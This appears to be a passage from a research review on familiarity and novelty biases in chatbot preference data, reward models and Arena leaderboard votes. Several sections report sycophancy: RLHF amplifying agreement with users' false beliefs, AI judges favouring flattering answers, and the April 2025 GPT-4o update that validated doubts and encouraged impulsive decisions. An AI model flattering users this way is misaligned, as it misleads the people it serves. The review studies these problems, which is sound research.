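These figures probably overstate the appeal of novelty itself, because the new system also interpreted each quotation in more detail, which may have improved its suggestions in other ways. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Its overview lists 10 participants in the first experiment instead of 100, and a table for the gap-filling task gives a total of 300 choices, although its entries add up to 1,000.

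In a separate survey of 964 people, the desire for novelty depended on the type of writing. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (novel), respondents gave fiction 4.4 and medical information 2.0. When asked about quotations, 62% leaned toward a very apt but slightly clichéd one over a novel but forced one, and 12% leaned the other way.

The quotation experiments and the HelpSteer result may both be right. Every quotation came from a human writer, and the researchers had checked that it suited the passage, so an unexpected one was unlikely to be a mistake. In HelpSteer, an unexpected phrase could easily be a model error. People choosing a quotation also wanted to impress or move a reader, while HelpSteer's prompts included many requests for summaries and rewrites, where originality matters less. Both results could occur if people dislike errors but enjoy apt surprises, whereas a general preference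 for typical text would not easily explain both.

### Less human-like answers

If people preferred whatever language they knew best, they might want chatbots to talk like other people. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found the opposite. They scored a text's human-like tone by asking how likely it was to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

tone = log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) / P("it said" + text)]

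These probabilities come from GPT-2, an older language model. A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score, and a block of computer code gets a negative one.

In five preference datasets, the preferred answers were on average less human-like than the rejected ones. One dataset contains blind votes from Chatbot Arena, and another is PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots. The largest difference, in PRISM, was only about 4%. For greetings in PRISM, the preferred answers were about 3% more human-like, but that could be due to chance.

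The preference for impersonal answers may be evidence against a familiarity bias, depending on what counts as familiar. Cheng and colleagues found that human-written answers had the most human-like tone, chatbot answers had less, and ordinary web pages had the least. Impersonal answers are therefore unlike conversation but fairly similar to the web text from which base models learn. The preference for them could be an example of the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe.

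Annotators may also have chosen the preferred answers for their quality. In several of Cheng and colleagues' examples, the rejected answer promised help or asked for clarification, while the preferred answer did the task. Many of the preferred answers also came from stronger models.

Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by training a version of Llama to sound less human. Annotators compared it with the original on 500 prompts where the two differed noticeably in tone. They preferred the less human-like version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some annotators liked the original's friendliness, while others found the less human-like version more concise or disliked an AI pretending to have feelings. Tone therefore had little overall effect when the same underlying model wrote both answers.

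### Similarity to the user's own style

People are also familiar with their own writing style and might favor a chatbot that shares it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowd workers hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama, half about an emotional experience and half about a factual topic. The researchers told the chatbot to match the user's style, told it to use a different style, or gave it no instructions about style.

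After each conversation, the workers rated how much they liked it and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own. The two ratings correlated strongly, at 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. But when three outsiders rated the similarity of style in 96 of the conversations, their ratings had no statistically significant correlation with the workers' ratings of liking (−0.19 and 0.19).

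Users may have noticed a similarity that outsiders missed. In one conversation about a surprise birthday party, the user gave the chatbot the top score for similarity, but the outsiders' average was 2.67. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user was responding to the enthusiasm the chatbot shared, while the outsiders were responding to differences in formality.

Liking could also have affected the similarity ratings. Someone who enjoys a conversation may feel afterward that the other party was similar to them. The workers gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so a good mood could have raised both.

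The outsiders' ratings were noisy, with agreement below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and this would weaken any correlation. If agreement was close to 0.25, the noise left after averaging three ratings would reduce a true correlation of 0.75 to about 0.53, still far above the correlation Numaya and colleagues found. Noise could explain more of the gap if agreement was much lower.

These results suggest that similarity measured by a computer or an outside expert may be a poor guide to how familiar an answer feels to someone voting blind. They also suggest caution about asking voters directly, since what they say may partly reflect how much they liked the response. Comparing how much users liked the chatbots with matching and differing instructions would avoid both problems, because the researchers, not the users, chose each chatbot's style.

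### Measuring what each rater has read

Typicality does not account for what each annotator has read, and there appears to be no published replication of Zhang and colleagues' estimate that measures raters' own chatbot use. Cheng and colleagues come closest, using data from PRISM, which recorded how familiar each participant was with language models. Familiarity made no significant difference to participants' preference for a less human-like tone. This is mild evidence against a strong effect of experience, but tone is only one part of style, and most participants in 2023 had had little time to get used to chatbots.

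The later PRISM-X dataset could support a better test. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned and compared four models without knowing which was which. The data include their choices and their use of language models at both times. Researchers could let the typicality weight depend on that use:

log-odds = difference in quality + (α + δ × chatbot use) × difference in typicality

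Researchers should measure typicality here with a model trained on chatbot answers, not on general text, so that it captures chatbot style. A positive δ would mean that heavy users favor that style more than light users do, as a familiarity bias predicts. A negative δ would suggest that heavy users had tired of it. If δ were close to zero and α stayed positive, the style would appeal to both groups about equally, perhaps because of its clarity.

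PRISM-X is limited for this purpose because all four of its models were versions of Llama, so their styles differed less than those of models from rival developers. The original PRISM study covered 21 models but told them to keep answers under 50 words, which left little room for formatting. PRISM-X participants also chose how much to use chatbots, so their existing preferences could affect the result.

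The test would also need a lot of data. With as many pairs as Zhang and colleagues had, split evenly between heavy and light users, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.25 in log-odds per standard deviation of typicality. The average effect in HelpSteer was about 0.35, so the bias would have to be roughly twice as strong in one group as in the other for a study of that size to detect the difference reliably.

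## How rating biases enter reward models

A small bias in people's choices can have a larger effect in training than on a leaderboard. A slight preference for a familiar layout could shape most of a chatbot's answers. Experiments that trace a bias through training mostly study features such as lists and flattery, which are easier to count or add than familiarity.

### From biased choices to a biased chatbot

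Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced a bias toward lists through every step of training. They removed all comparisons containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list. The reward model scored the list version higher in 51% of pairs, so it was almost neutral.

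They then added a few hundred comparisons, 0.7% of the data, in which the answer with the list always won. After this, the list version scored higher 77.5% of the time. Adding only 0.14% raised the figure to 71.5%.

These added comparisons gave the reward model an unusually strong signal because they all favored lists, and no list lost in any other comparison in the data. Real raters are less consistent, so the experiment shows how easily a reward model learns a cue but doesn't measure how strong a natural bias would be.

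Finally, the researchers trained versions of Llama 3 with these reward models. After training, the chatbots used more lists and bold text, even with the reward model trained without the biased additions. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring the chatbot's newest answers during training than when it scored one fixed batch. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues explain that a chatbot can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

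### Why training can enlarge the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. The same reasoning applies to any feature an answer either has or lacks. As in the typicality formula, β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If answers with the feature earn g more reward than equally good answers without it, training to the optimum gives

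new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(g/β)

If raters choose an answer with a list over an equally good one without a list 55% of the time, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly gives lists an extra reward of 0.2.

| β | Answers with lists after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' 55–45 split in favor of lists. With a smaller β, it writes lists much more often than that, because training to maximize reward favors the higher-scoring format even when raters only slightly preferred it.

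Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 in one training method and an initial penalty of 0.01 in another. The table isn't a prediction of results at those settings, because real training stops before reaching the optimum and reward models differ in scale.

The effect also depends on how often the starting model uses lists. If only 1% of its answers had lists, a β of 0.1 would raise the share to about 7%, not 88%.

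Training a chatbot on human preferences can make a feature less common even if that feature usually wins. Suppose lists win 60% of the time in nine out of ten equally common kinds of request, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, such as condolence letters. Lists win 54% of all comparisons, but their log-odds of winning average about −0.09 across the ten kinds. A reward model that didn't distinguish between kinds of request would still score lists slightly higher. One that did would give lists a penalty in condolence letters that outweighed its small bonuses for them elsewhere. Light training with this second model would make the chatbot use fewer lists overall.

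To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies amplified the reward's existing tendency, so agreement with the user rose on questions where the reward favored it and fell on the others. On most questions, the reward favored correcting the user.

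### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model can also acquire a bias that its raters don't have. If experts write better answers and also use more jargon, raters will often choose answers with jargon, and the reward model may learn to reward the jargon itself.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, separated such features from quality. They studied length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the preferred version.

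Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of the pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and lowest for lists, at 12.6%. The figure for lists is low partly because both the models and people usually chose the structured version, the models 89.5% of the time and people about as often. Two judges who each picked the list at that rate without reading the answers would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

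Comparing such percentages can also make a reward model look more biased than it is. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would add only about 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon. If two answers were otherwise identical, the one with jargon would then score higher every time, although raters would choose it only 54% of the time.

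That can't explain the whole gap, because on average people slightly disliked responses with more of the five features, while reward models gave them higher scores. Across the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models.

House style could enter a reward model in the same way. If the best chatbots happen to share a layout, raters may choose their answers for the content, but the reward model may still learn to reward the layout. Later chatbots would then use that layout more, even though no rater had a familiarity bias.

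Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The reward model's average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but its disagreement on lists rose to 17.3%. People in this test liked lists, so teaching the reward model to avoid them made it less accurate on that feature.

### Higher scores for common words

One result looks more like a familiarity bias. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated the test with "best" and "worst", then checked whether more common English words scored higher.

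Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could explain high scores for common words on the first two questions. The researchers therefore also adjusted for each word's sentiment.

| Question | Models favoring common words | After adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

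Sentiment accounts for much of the pattern on the positive questions but not on the negative one. Christian and colleagues compare the remaining effect to the mere-exposure effect, but they didn't measure what the raters had read or whether they preferred common words.

Another possible cause is the language model from which developers usually build a reward model. That model has already learned to predict text and gives common words higher probabilities. Some of this tendency may remain when it learns to score answers.

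A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), makes this explanation more plausible. It found that reward models built from Meta's Llama tended to favor words about achievement and freedom, while those built from Google's Gemma favored words about love and relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data, and it was present in the original language models' word probabilities before any preference training. The study tested words about values rather than common words, but it shows that a reward model can inherit preferences from its language model that its raters never expressed.

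Training a reward model on random labels is a direct way to check whether it inherits a bias from raters. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly switched the winner and loser in half of a dataset's comparisons, so the labels contained no information about people's preferences. The resulting reward scores still tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39). Researchers could test the effect of common words on reward scores the same way, and if it survived random labels, raters could not be its source.

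### Choices people did not make

Wu also tested how firmly people hold the preferences that reward models learn. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of those pairs, Wu used the next page to present the rejected answer as the person's choice and ask them to explain it. People failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

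The 91% isn't an error rate for preference data, because annotation sites don't secretly swap answers. Participants also saw only one answer when they explained their choice, so some may have had a preference but forgotten the text. However, about a third of the explanations described the answer originally chosen, which suggests some memory of it.

Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a better sign of weak preferences. People can explain a choice they didn't make, which is another reason to be cautious about annotators' written explanations.

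Weak preferences matter most if they are biased. Random mistakes move every preference in the data toward 50%, whether the preference is reasonable or not. If one vote in ten is accidentally reversed, a 70% preference for accurate answers becomes 66%, and a 55% preference for a familiar style becomes 54%.

But suppose raters have no real preference in 40% of comparisons and pick the more familiar style in 60% of those. If quality doesn't favor either style in the rest, the familiar style wins 54% of all comparisons. More votes won't remove this bias, because the errors favor the familiar style on average. Under the earlier formula with a β of 0.1, that style's share of answers would rise from 50% to about 83%.

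Wu found that labeling mistakes do more damage in close comparisons. Reversing the 30% of labels on which a reward model was least certain left it able to learn almost nothing, while reversing the clearest 30% did little harm. A familiarity bias would be far less extreme, since it would change only some of the close choices.

Developers could easily miss such problems. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

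### AI judges in place of people

Replacing human raters with AI judges would avoid human boredom and habit, but AI judges have their own biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wataoka and colleagues that AI judges give easily predictable text higher scores than people do. This resembles a preference for typical text, although the text is predictable to the judge rather than to a human reader.

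The training that turns a language model into a chatbot makes the model's writing more predictable, so it might also teach the model to favor predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested two families of small models at each stage of training, both as writers of short stories and as judges.

The trained models' stories were more predictable, by 7 to 9% in one family and 24 to 25% in the other, as measured by a model from outside the family. But the judges' preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 5 points even for the pairs that differed most. Training therefore added little to whatever preference the judges had at the start.

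Nearly all of the change in the writing came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they learned from preferences. So raters' choices were probably not the main reason the stories became more predictable in these two model families. Larger models may behave differently, and the test used only ten story prompts.

The researchers also tried to create pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality. Making stories less predictable often made them incoherent, and the two human raters preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. A judge that favors predictable text may therefore be right in some cases. This possibility is also a problem for the HelpSteer estimate.

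Another possible cause is that models favor their own writing. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products based on descriptions written by people or by AI. The models usually chose the product with the AI description, while human research assistants usually preferred the one with the human description. People also preferred GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers, so models may sometimes choose AI text because it is better.

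In a later version of the experiment, five models each wrote descriptions and judged those by all five. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the results to see whether models favored their own text beyond their general preference for AI writing. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would have had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

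The general preference was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and declares this as a competing interest, but the analysis uses public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

A developer can avoid a model's preference for its own text by using another company's model as the judge. A preference that both models share is harder to avoid, and the other model may favor the same style. A preference for flattery could be a similar problem. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

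### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

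To see how this could happen, suppose the main reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3, while user ratings raise it by 0.5. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, flattery lowers the total score by 0.14. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.02. Training would then encourage the flattery it had discouraged, although neither users nor the main reward had changed.

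Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

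In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer. It resembles a rating taken before a novelty effect has faded, such as a first-session rating in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots.

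But the update is weak evidence for a novelty effect. OpenAI doesn't name novelty as a cause or report how individual users' ratings changed. The problem became clear within three days, while enjoyment in the trial converged over weeks. The objections also went beyond boredom, since the model validated people's doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. People may like such answers every time and still be worse off, in which case waiting for the novelty to fade would not correct the ratings.

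### Whether the loop closes

These findings suggest a possible feedback loop in which raters favor a style, training makes it more common, people read more of it, and the next raters favor it even more because it has become familiar. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Raters favor conventional text at equal quality | Estimated from HelpSteer, but clarity may explain much of it |
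| A reward model learns a small cue | Measured for lists and bold text that researchers added |
| Training makes the rewarded feature more common | Measured for formatting and for agreement with users |
| People read large amounts of the style | 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI, but preference datasets rarely record what raters have read |
| This reading makes raters favor the style | Not established by these experiments |

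The last link would make the process a loop, but Wu lists it among the questions that *Aligning to Illusions* does not address. Repeated reading could strengthen or weaken a preference, as the opposite trends in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggest.

The size of this link would determine how far the bias could grow. Suppose raters start with a bias of 0.1 log-odds toward a style, and each round of training and reading adds a further bias equal to a fraction k of the previous addition. If k is between −1 and 1, the total approaches

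0.1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the bias doubles to 0.2, or about 35 Elo points. If people tire of the style and k is −0.5, the bias settles at about 0.07, or 12 points. Only a k of 1 or more would keep the bias growing until almost every answer used the style.

Researchers could estimate k by randomly assigning raters to read one of two styles for several weeks. They would then train a separate reward model on each group's blind votes, using the same base model and pairs for both. If the loop exists, each reward model should give higher scores to the style its raters had been reading.

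If a feedback loop had already finished, both answers in every comparison would have the same style, so preference data might not reveal the loop.

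## Whether blind leaderboard votes favor new models

The most direct test of whether blind voters favor new models would track an unchanged model's win rate against unchanged opponents over the weeks since its release. If voters do favor new models, the win rate should be highest at first and then fall. No published study appears to have run this test. Research on Arena's votes offers indirect evidence, and it points to other reasons why a new model's score might start high.

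### The missing test

For two frozen models A and B, the log-odds that A wins in week t would be

log-odds = a − b + g(t − tA) − g(t − tB)

Here a and b are the models' lasting strengths, tA and tB are their release weeks, and g is the bonus a model gets at a given age. The test works best against an opponent that has been on the site long enough for its own bonus to disappear.

If the bonus starts at 0.3 and halves every four weeks, as in the earlier example, a newcomer would win 57.4% of decisive votes against an equally good established model at launch, 53.7% after four weeks and 50.9% after twelve. If every model lost the same amount of appeal each month forever, the test would miss it, because both models would decline together and the win rate would not change. But novelty should fade quickly at first and then level off, which the test can detect.

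Arena has enough votes to test for a drop in a model's rating. Detecting a drop of 35 Elo points between two periods with 80% power takes about 1,600 decisive votes in each period, or several times more if votes from the same week tend to shift together. Claude 3 Opus alone took part in 168,103 battles in the five months after it arrived in March 2024, according to Chen and colleagues' model list, compiled from Arena's public log.

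Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) come closest to a launch test in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, although they were studying something else. Using the same log, they found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. For two versions of one model, the log-odds of a win are 1.37 times the value calculated from their scores.

Two checks tested whether launch periods were responsible for the one-sidedness. The multiplier was 1.64 after dropping each model's first four weeks, and 1.36 when every model got a new score each week. This shows that launch votes don't explain the one-sidedness, but they could still be biased. A bonus for new models could raise a newcomer's results against every opponent without making votes between related models any more lopsided. The weekly scores could be used to test for a launch effect if someone lined them up by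 weeks since release and anchored them to old, unchanged models.

The finding also matters for interpreting launch announcements, because developers often compare a new version with the previous one, and votes are most one-sided in those comparisons. Based on overall scores, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating its sibling yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive battles. A new version can therefore beat its predecessor by more than its leaderboard score predicts, even if novelty has no effect on votes.

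### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues did the most detailed study of how Arena's verdicts change over time. They analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. The votes covered 2,231 pairs drawn from 106 models, 33 of them dated snapshots and 73 with fixed downloadable weights. They excluded 23 names, such as "gemini-pro", because the model behind each name could have changed.

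Their basic equation is

chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023

The pair's own level, called a pair fixed effect, accounts for how good the two models are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed. Without the fixed effect, the share of rejections could fall simply because better models had joined the site. Chen and colleagues ran the same analysis for the other possible verdicts.

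| Verdict on the same pair | Change per month, May 2023–August 2024 | Change per month, January–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Rejections averaged 17.1% of votes, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The rise also appears without any statistical model. Rejections rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

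Relative verdicts were much steadier than rejections, which rose by about 14 percentage points over seven months in 2024. When two models differed by at least 20 rating points, the stronger one won about two-thirds of decisive votes, and this share had no trend over those months. The 95% interval for its total change is −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, or about 15 Elo points in either direction.

The stronger model's share was less steady during 2023, when it fell as far as 9.4 points below its May level, equivalent to a lead shrinking by roughly 70 Elo points. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below the May level. A fading launch bonus for the strongest early models could have caused the fall, but nearly every model was new to voters because Arena had just opened, and a bonus that both sides shared would have canceled out. The early months also had few votes and few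 models, and people may have begun asking questions that separated the models less clearly.

### Changes in prompts or changes in voters

Rejections of the same models could have risen because people asked harder questions. Chen and colleagues adjusted for each prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length, and for whether the conversation continued. These adjustments lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. On easy, single-turn English prompts, the monthly rise was still 1.30 points.

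The log omits the prompts' text, so these controls could have missed some changes in the prompts. To explain the whole trend, the unrecorded features would have to be linked to it 36 times as strongly as the recorded ones under a common assumption, and 2.7 times as strongly under a more cautious one. It is therefore unlikely, though possible, that prompts alone explain the trend.

The website also changed. Its programmers edited the battle page's code 56 times, and 11 of those edits were large. When Chen and colleagues measured the trend only within the periods between edits, rejections still rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely they divided the periods.

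A frozen model's settings might also change, such as its limit on answer length. To check for this, the researchers tracked the length of each model's answers. Only 8 of the 40 models met their strict rule for steady length, and Llama 3 70B's answers grew 5.9% longer each month. Rejections rose by 1.16 points a month even when both models' answer lengths were steady, so changes in length don't explain the trend. Such changes could still distort a launch test, because length affects votes.

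A change in who voted can't fully explain the rise in rejections. Among voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each identifier only with itself. A stricter comparison, limited to votes that one identifier cast on the same pair more than a month apart, showed a rise of 2.30 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.3.

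Newcomers also became more likely to reject both answers. Someone casting a first recorded vote in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to do so than someone casting a first recorded vote on the same pair in May 2023. They can't have learned a higher standard from voting on Arena, but they may have learned it from using chatbots elsewhere, or different kinds of people may have started to visit.

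This complicates the launch test because a popular chatbot's style might stop seeming new within days of release, even to people who have never seen it in a battle.

Chen and colleagues also tested for a contrast effect, in which an excellent answer makes the next ones look worse. Arena chooses the models, so the strength of those in a voter's previous battle was largely random. Voters were no more likely to reject a pair when the better model in their previous battle was 100 points stronger. When the researchers compared votes only within the same voter, rejections were 0.25 percentage points less likely. This fits the earlier prediction from adaptation-level theory.

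Major launches had inconsistent effects on other models. The rejection rate for unchanged pairs rose by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, but fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived a month earlier. The largest increase, 8.7 points in August 2024, coincided with a new ChatGPT model and a rise in traffic from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day. Some of the August votes may have come from people who didn't usually visit.

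### How a flat average can hide a launch bonus

The flat trend in relative verdicts does not rule out a bonus for new models, because Chen and colleagues measured time by calendar date rather than by a model's age, and they tracked the stronger model in each pair, which may be either the newer or the older one.

Suppose a strong newcomer beats an established model in 70% of decisive votes at launch and 66% three months later. In a second pair, the established model is stronger, and its share against the newcomer rises from 62% to 66% over the same period. Each newcomer's share fell four points, but the stronger model's share, averaged across the two pairs, stayed at 66%.

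The flat trend does rule out some fading novelty bonuses. Half the votes came from pairs of models that voters compared over about two months or less. In that time, a 52-point Elo bonus for the newer model that halves every four weeks would lower a stronger newcomer's vote share by about 2.5 percentage points a month and raise a stronger veteran's share by about as much. If the newcomer was stronger in 60% of pairs, the stronger model's average share would fall by 0.5 percentage points a month, which is outside the study's 95% interval of about 0.25 points either way.

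If new models were stronger only half the time, however, a launch bonus of any size would cancel out in the pooled share. Pairs of two old or two new models would dilute it further. The result is therefore some evidence against a large bonus, but the strength of that evidence depends on the mix of pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled share could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

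A small change to the analysis would address most of this problem. Researchers could track the share won by the newer model instead of the stronger one, and count weeks from the newer model's first battle instead of months from May 2023. Any bonus for new models that fades over time would then shift the result in the same direction.

### Frozen pairs as a reference

Rising standards make it hard to tell whether a particular model is getting worse. Chen and colleagues propose a correction that works like difference-in-differences, with other frozen models as the control group.

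For example, suppose rejections on one model's pairs rise from 15% to 20% between May and August, while rejections on frozen pairs that don't include this model rise by 4 points. Subtracting those 4 points leaves a 1-point rise specific to the model.

The researchers tested this correction on the 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the correction, 17 of them seemed to be getting worse, with rejections on their pairs rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a clear upward trend and one had a clear downward trend. The test is convincing because each model's monthly corrections came entirely from votes on other models.

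The same subtraction can help reveal a novelty effect in win rates, as in the earlier leaderboard example. But it would not remove a launch bonus from a rating, because only the new model receives it.

The method requires a site to keep old models in its battles. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models they tracked, without announcing it. Retiring a weak model improves the site for visitors, but it also removes a fixed reference for measuring later votes.

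### Two versions of GPT-4

Rating gaps are hard to explain after the fact, as two versions of GPT-4 showed in 2023. Arena had combined all votes for GPT-4 until Chiang and colleagues separated its versions that December. The March version (gpt-4-0314) then had a rating of 1201, and the June version that replaced it (gpt-4-0613) had 1152. With a 49-point gap, the older version would be expected to win about 57% of decisive votes. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 had declined.

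OpenAI's service switched from the March version to the June version on June 27, and Arena then retired the older one. Voters had judged the March version in the spring, while almost all votes on the June version came later. Chiang and colleagues offered three possible explanations. A fourth, which they didn't mention, is a launch bonus, since the spring votes came within about three months of GPT-4's release.

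| Explanation | What should happen if the March version returns |
|---|---|
| Voters or their prompts changed after June | Its lead shrinks when both versions face the same voters |
| It never met the stronger models added later | Its rating changes once it does |
| Voters prefer its answers | It keeps its lead |
| Its early votes included a launch bonus | It does worse than in the spring |

The team put the March version back on the site, where voters also compared it directly with the June version. After about 1,000 new votes, the team described the March version's performance as still robust. This supports the simplest explanation, that voters preferred the older version's answers, and counts against the idea that it did well mainly because it was newly released.

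But if about 640 of the 1,000 votes were decisive, the margin of error is roughly 27 Elo points either way, so the March version could have lost half its lead without the retest detecting it. Chiang and colleagues presented the retest as a preliminary result.

GPT-3.5 went through a similar change of version, but its June version scored slightly higher than its March version, 1112 against 1106. A general change among voters would probably have affected both families, so it is a less likely cause of the GPT-4 gap. The comparison is weaker evidence about novelty, because people had been using GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT since late 2022 and its style was no longer new by the spring. The next GPT-3.5 version, from November 2023, had an unexpectedly low rating after more than 5,000 votes, so any launch bonus was too small to make up for whatever voters disliked.

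A much better comparison is now possible. By summer 2024, the March version of GPT-4 had appeared in 59,852 battles and the June version in 96,284. Both are also among the eight models whose answers stayed about the same length in Chen and colleagues' checks.

### Newer models or better models

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, reports that voters on average prefer more recently released models. The preliminary draft, dated December 2025, uses 241,768 Arena battles from summer 2024 and April to July 2025, and bases its estimates on those in English. The result appears to show that models gain votes for being new, which should concern leaderboard operators.

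Caoui's approach comes from economics, where researchers infer what buyers value from what they choose. The value a voter gets from an answer is

value = features of the answer + capabilities of the model + unexplained quality + chance

The analysis first gives each model an overall score, adjusted for features of its answers, including tone, formatting and how easy the text is to read. It then checks which of the models' capabilities, including their scores on standard tests, go with high overall scores.

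The statement about recent models is based on the first step, in which a chart of overall scores shows that later models tend to score higher. The second step doesn't include release date as a variable, so the analysis never compares an old model and a new one with equal capabilities.

Better capabilities could easily explain the pattern. In Caoui's estimates, each 10 points on a 100-point index of test results adds about 0.34 to the log-odds of winning. A model that scores 30 points higher on the index than its predecessor would gain about 178 Elo points, more than three times the launch bonus in the earlier example.

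When Caoui controls for test results, voters like reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, less than other models, perhaps because they are slower. Yet reasoning models are among the highest-scoring models in the chart. New models could likewise score well because they are more capable, even if newness itself makes no difference to voters or counts against a model.

Adding release date to the second step would help only a little. Newer models are probably also better in many ways that standard tests miss, and the estimated effect of release date would include those improvements. A better approach would be to use each model's age at the time of the vote. The model's overall score would account for its lasting quality, and the age would show whether the same model did better when it was new.

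Caoui's data could support this only for short periods, because just four models appear in both sets of battles. One set includes 55 models and the other 52, for a total of 103 different models.

The draft also assumes that the standard behind a "both are bad" vote stays the same, but Chen and colleagues found that it rose in 2023 and 2024. If it kept rising, voters held models from 2025 to a higher standard than models from 2024, and the 2025 models' scores are too low by comparison. Caoui refers to an appendix for a version with a changing standard, but that appendix is blank. Correcting for the rising standard would probably make voters' preference for recent models look stronger, but it wouldn't show whether that preference comes from newness or quality.

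### Picking the best of many private versions

New models often reach the top of Arena's leaderboard as soon as they appear. On November 14, 2024, an experimental Gemini model from Google took first place. A new version of ChatGPT-4o displaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. The models may have been improving that fast, or voters may have liked the novelty.

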